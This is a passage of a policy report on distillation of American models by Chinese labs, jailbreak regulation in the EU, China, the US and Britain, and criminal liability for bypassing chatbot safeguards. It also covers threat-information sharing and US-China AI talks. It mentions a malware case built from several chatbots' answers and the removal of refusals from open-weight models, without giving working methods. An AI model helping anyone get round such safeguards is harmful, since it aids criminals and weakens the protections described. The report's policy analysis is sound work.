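Small amounts of distilled data can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. These results suggest that the collected answers could have helped a great deal, but they don't establish how much of any particular model's ability came from them. Just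 Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one company.

The advisory says that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable's answers could have contributed only late in K3's training. Fable was available for three days in June and then from July 1, and American and British government testers were examining K3 in July. A Chinese company could measure how much answers from American models help by training two copies of a model, one with those answers and one without. However, no company has an incentive to publish the result.

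The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a warning would prompt the distillers to switch accounts. A legitimate company that sends huge numbers of requests could also get worse answers and never learn why. Anthropic had dropped a similar hidden restriction on Fable in June after critics objected.

Limits on hosted American models also don't stop people from downloading Chinese ones. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees have a reason to stress this danger, because they want the United States to build competing open models, but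 an American country ban could hardly have prevented such an attack. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so country limits may soon apply in both directions.

### What the law asks of developers

No major jurisdiction requires developers to make jailbreaks impossible or sets a maximum success rate for them. The European Union comes closest to imposing a general duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice calls for signatories to have safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and gives jailbreaking as an example. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August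 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also covers open-weight models above its risk threshold. It's hard to see how their developers could meet the same standard, since users can remove a downloaded model's refusals.

China's rules focus more on policing users. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, providers should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that warrant refusal and at most 5% of a set that warrant an answer. This measures both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals, but a high score on plainly worded questions is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

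The United States has no general federal law on jailbreak resistance. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow their published plans and report critical safety incidents. A company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, but its Online Safety Act requires some chatbot services to deal with illegal content.

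### When a user commits an offence

Bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is generally not a crime in itself in Western countries, though it usually breaks the provider's terms. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorized access merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. That reasoning probably also protects customers who jailbreak a chatbot from their own accounts, although the case did not involve chatbots. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot with a stolen access key has a much weaker defence, because they had no right to use the account.

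A user's criminal liability usually depends mainly on what they ask for and what they do with the answer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or obtain a tool intending to use it for hacking, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, even possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A British user who gets bomb instructions through a jailbreak could therefore be prosecuted before doing anything with them. American law generally requires more, such as intent that someone use the instructions for a violent crime.

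In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year prison sentence for creating malware using generative AI. Japanese newspapers reported that he had gathered the parts from several chatbots without revealing what they were for. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had jailbroken a chatbot, because the offence was creating the malware.

This approach protects researchers who test models without making anything harmful. It also means the law rarely applies to people who only sell jailbreak prompts, unless prosecutors can show they meant to help with a crime.

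### Sharing information and testing together

Companies could trace distillers and criminals more easily by pooling what they each see. They share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that, as of April, uncertainty about antitrust law had limited this sharing. Competitors that coordinate whom to refuse could look like a cartel. In 2014, US antitrust agencies resolved a similar worry about cybersecurity by stating that narrow sharing of threat information was generally lawful. The Just Security article was written by a member of an organization that has asked the agencies to do the same for AI.

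For shared information to be useful, a company would have to reveal the network addresses, payment patterns and prompts connected with an attack. Competitors could learn from these about its customers and where its safeguards failed. The White House promised in April to pass threat information to American developers, and the September advisory called for sharing with allied nations too. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Sharing could still improve detection even if it doesn't frighten them, because a proxy network that one company has identified may also be using another company's models.

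Governments can test open-weight models together more easily than hosted ones. The American and British institutes could test Kimi K3 together without Moonshot's help because its weights were available. Testing a hosted model's safeguards thoroughly takes more trust. The British testers of OpenAI's models had inside information that would be just as useful to an attacker. A Chinese institute would need similar access to test American safeguards properly, and American companies are unlikely to grant it.

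### Talks between the United States and China

One of the first aims of the current US-China talks was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

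The aim became less specific in September. After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official descriptions of the dialogue and the channel, which do not mention non-state actors. By mid-November, each side planned to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It also reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

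The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment covers the two countries' own forces, not criminals who jailbreak chatbots. Bessent still described an American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

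Cooperation against non-state actors would require both governments to disclose information they now keep secret. A useful American warning about a jailbreak would describe a weakness in an American model, which Chinese intelligence could exploit before the company fixed it. China would have to say which of its models criminals were using and what its providers had learned from users' conversations. Both would have to admit failures to a rival that might publicize them. They could reduce the risk by exchanging details of criminals' servers and accounts while leaving out the working prompts, as CERT/CC did in its public notice.

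Neither government has an obvious office to do this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, while officials with authority lack technical expertise. A jailbreak alert might therefore pass through several agencies on each side before reaching anyone who could reproduce the jailbreak.
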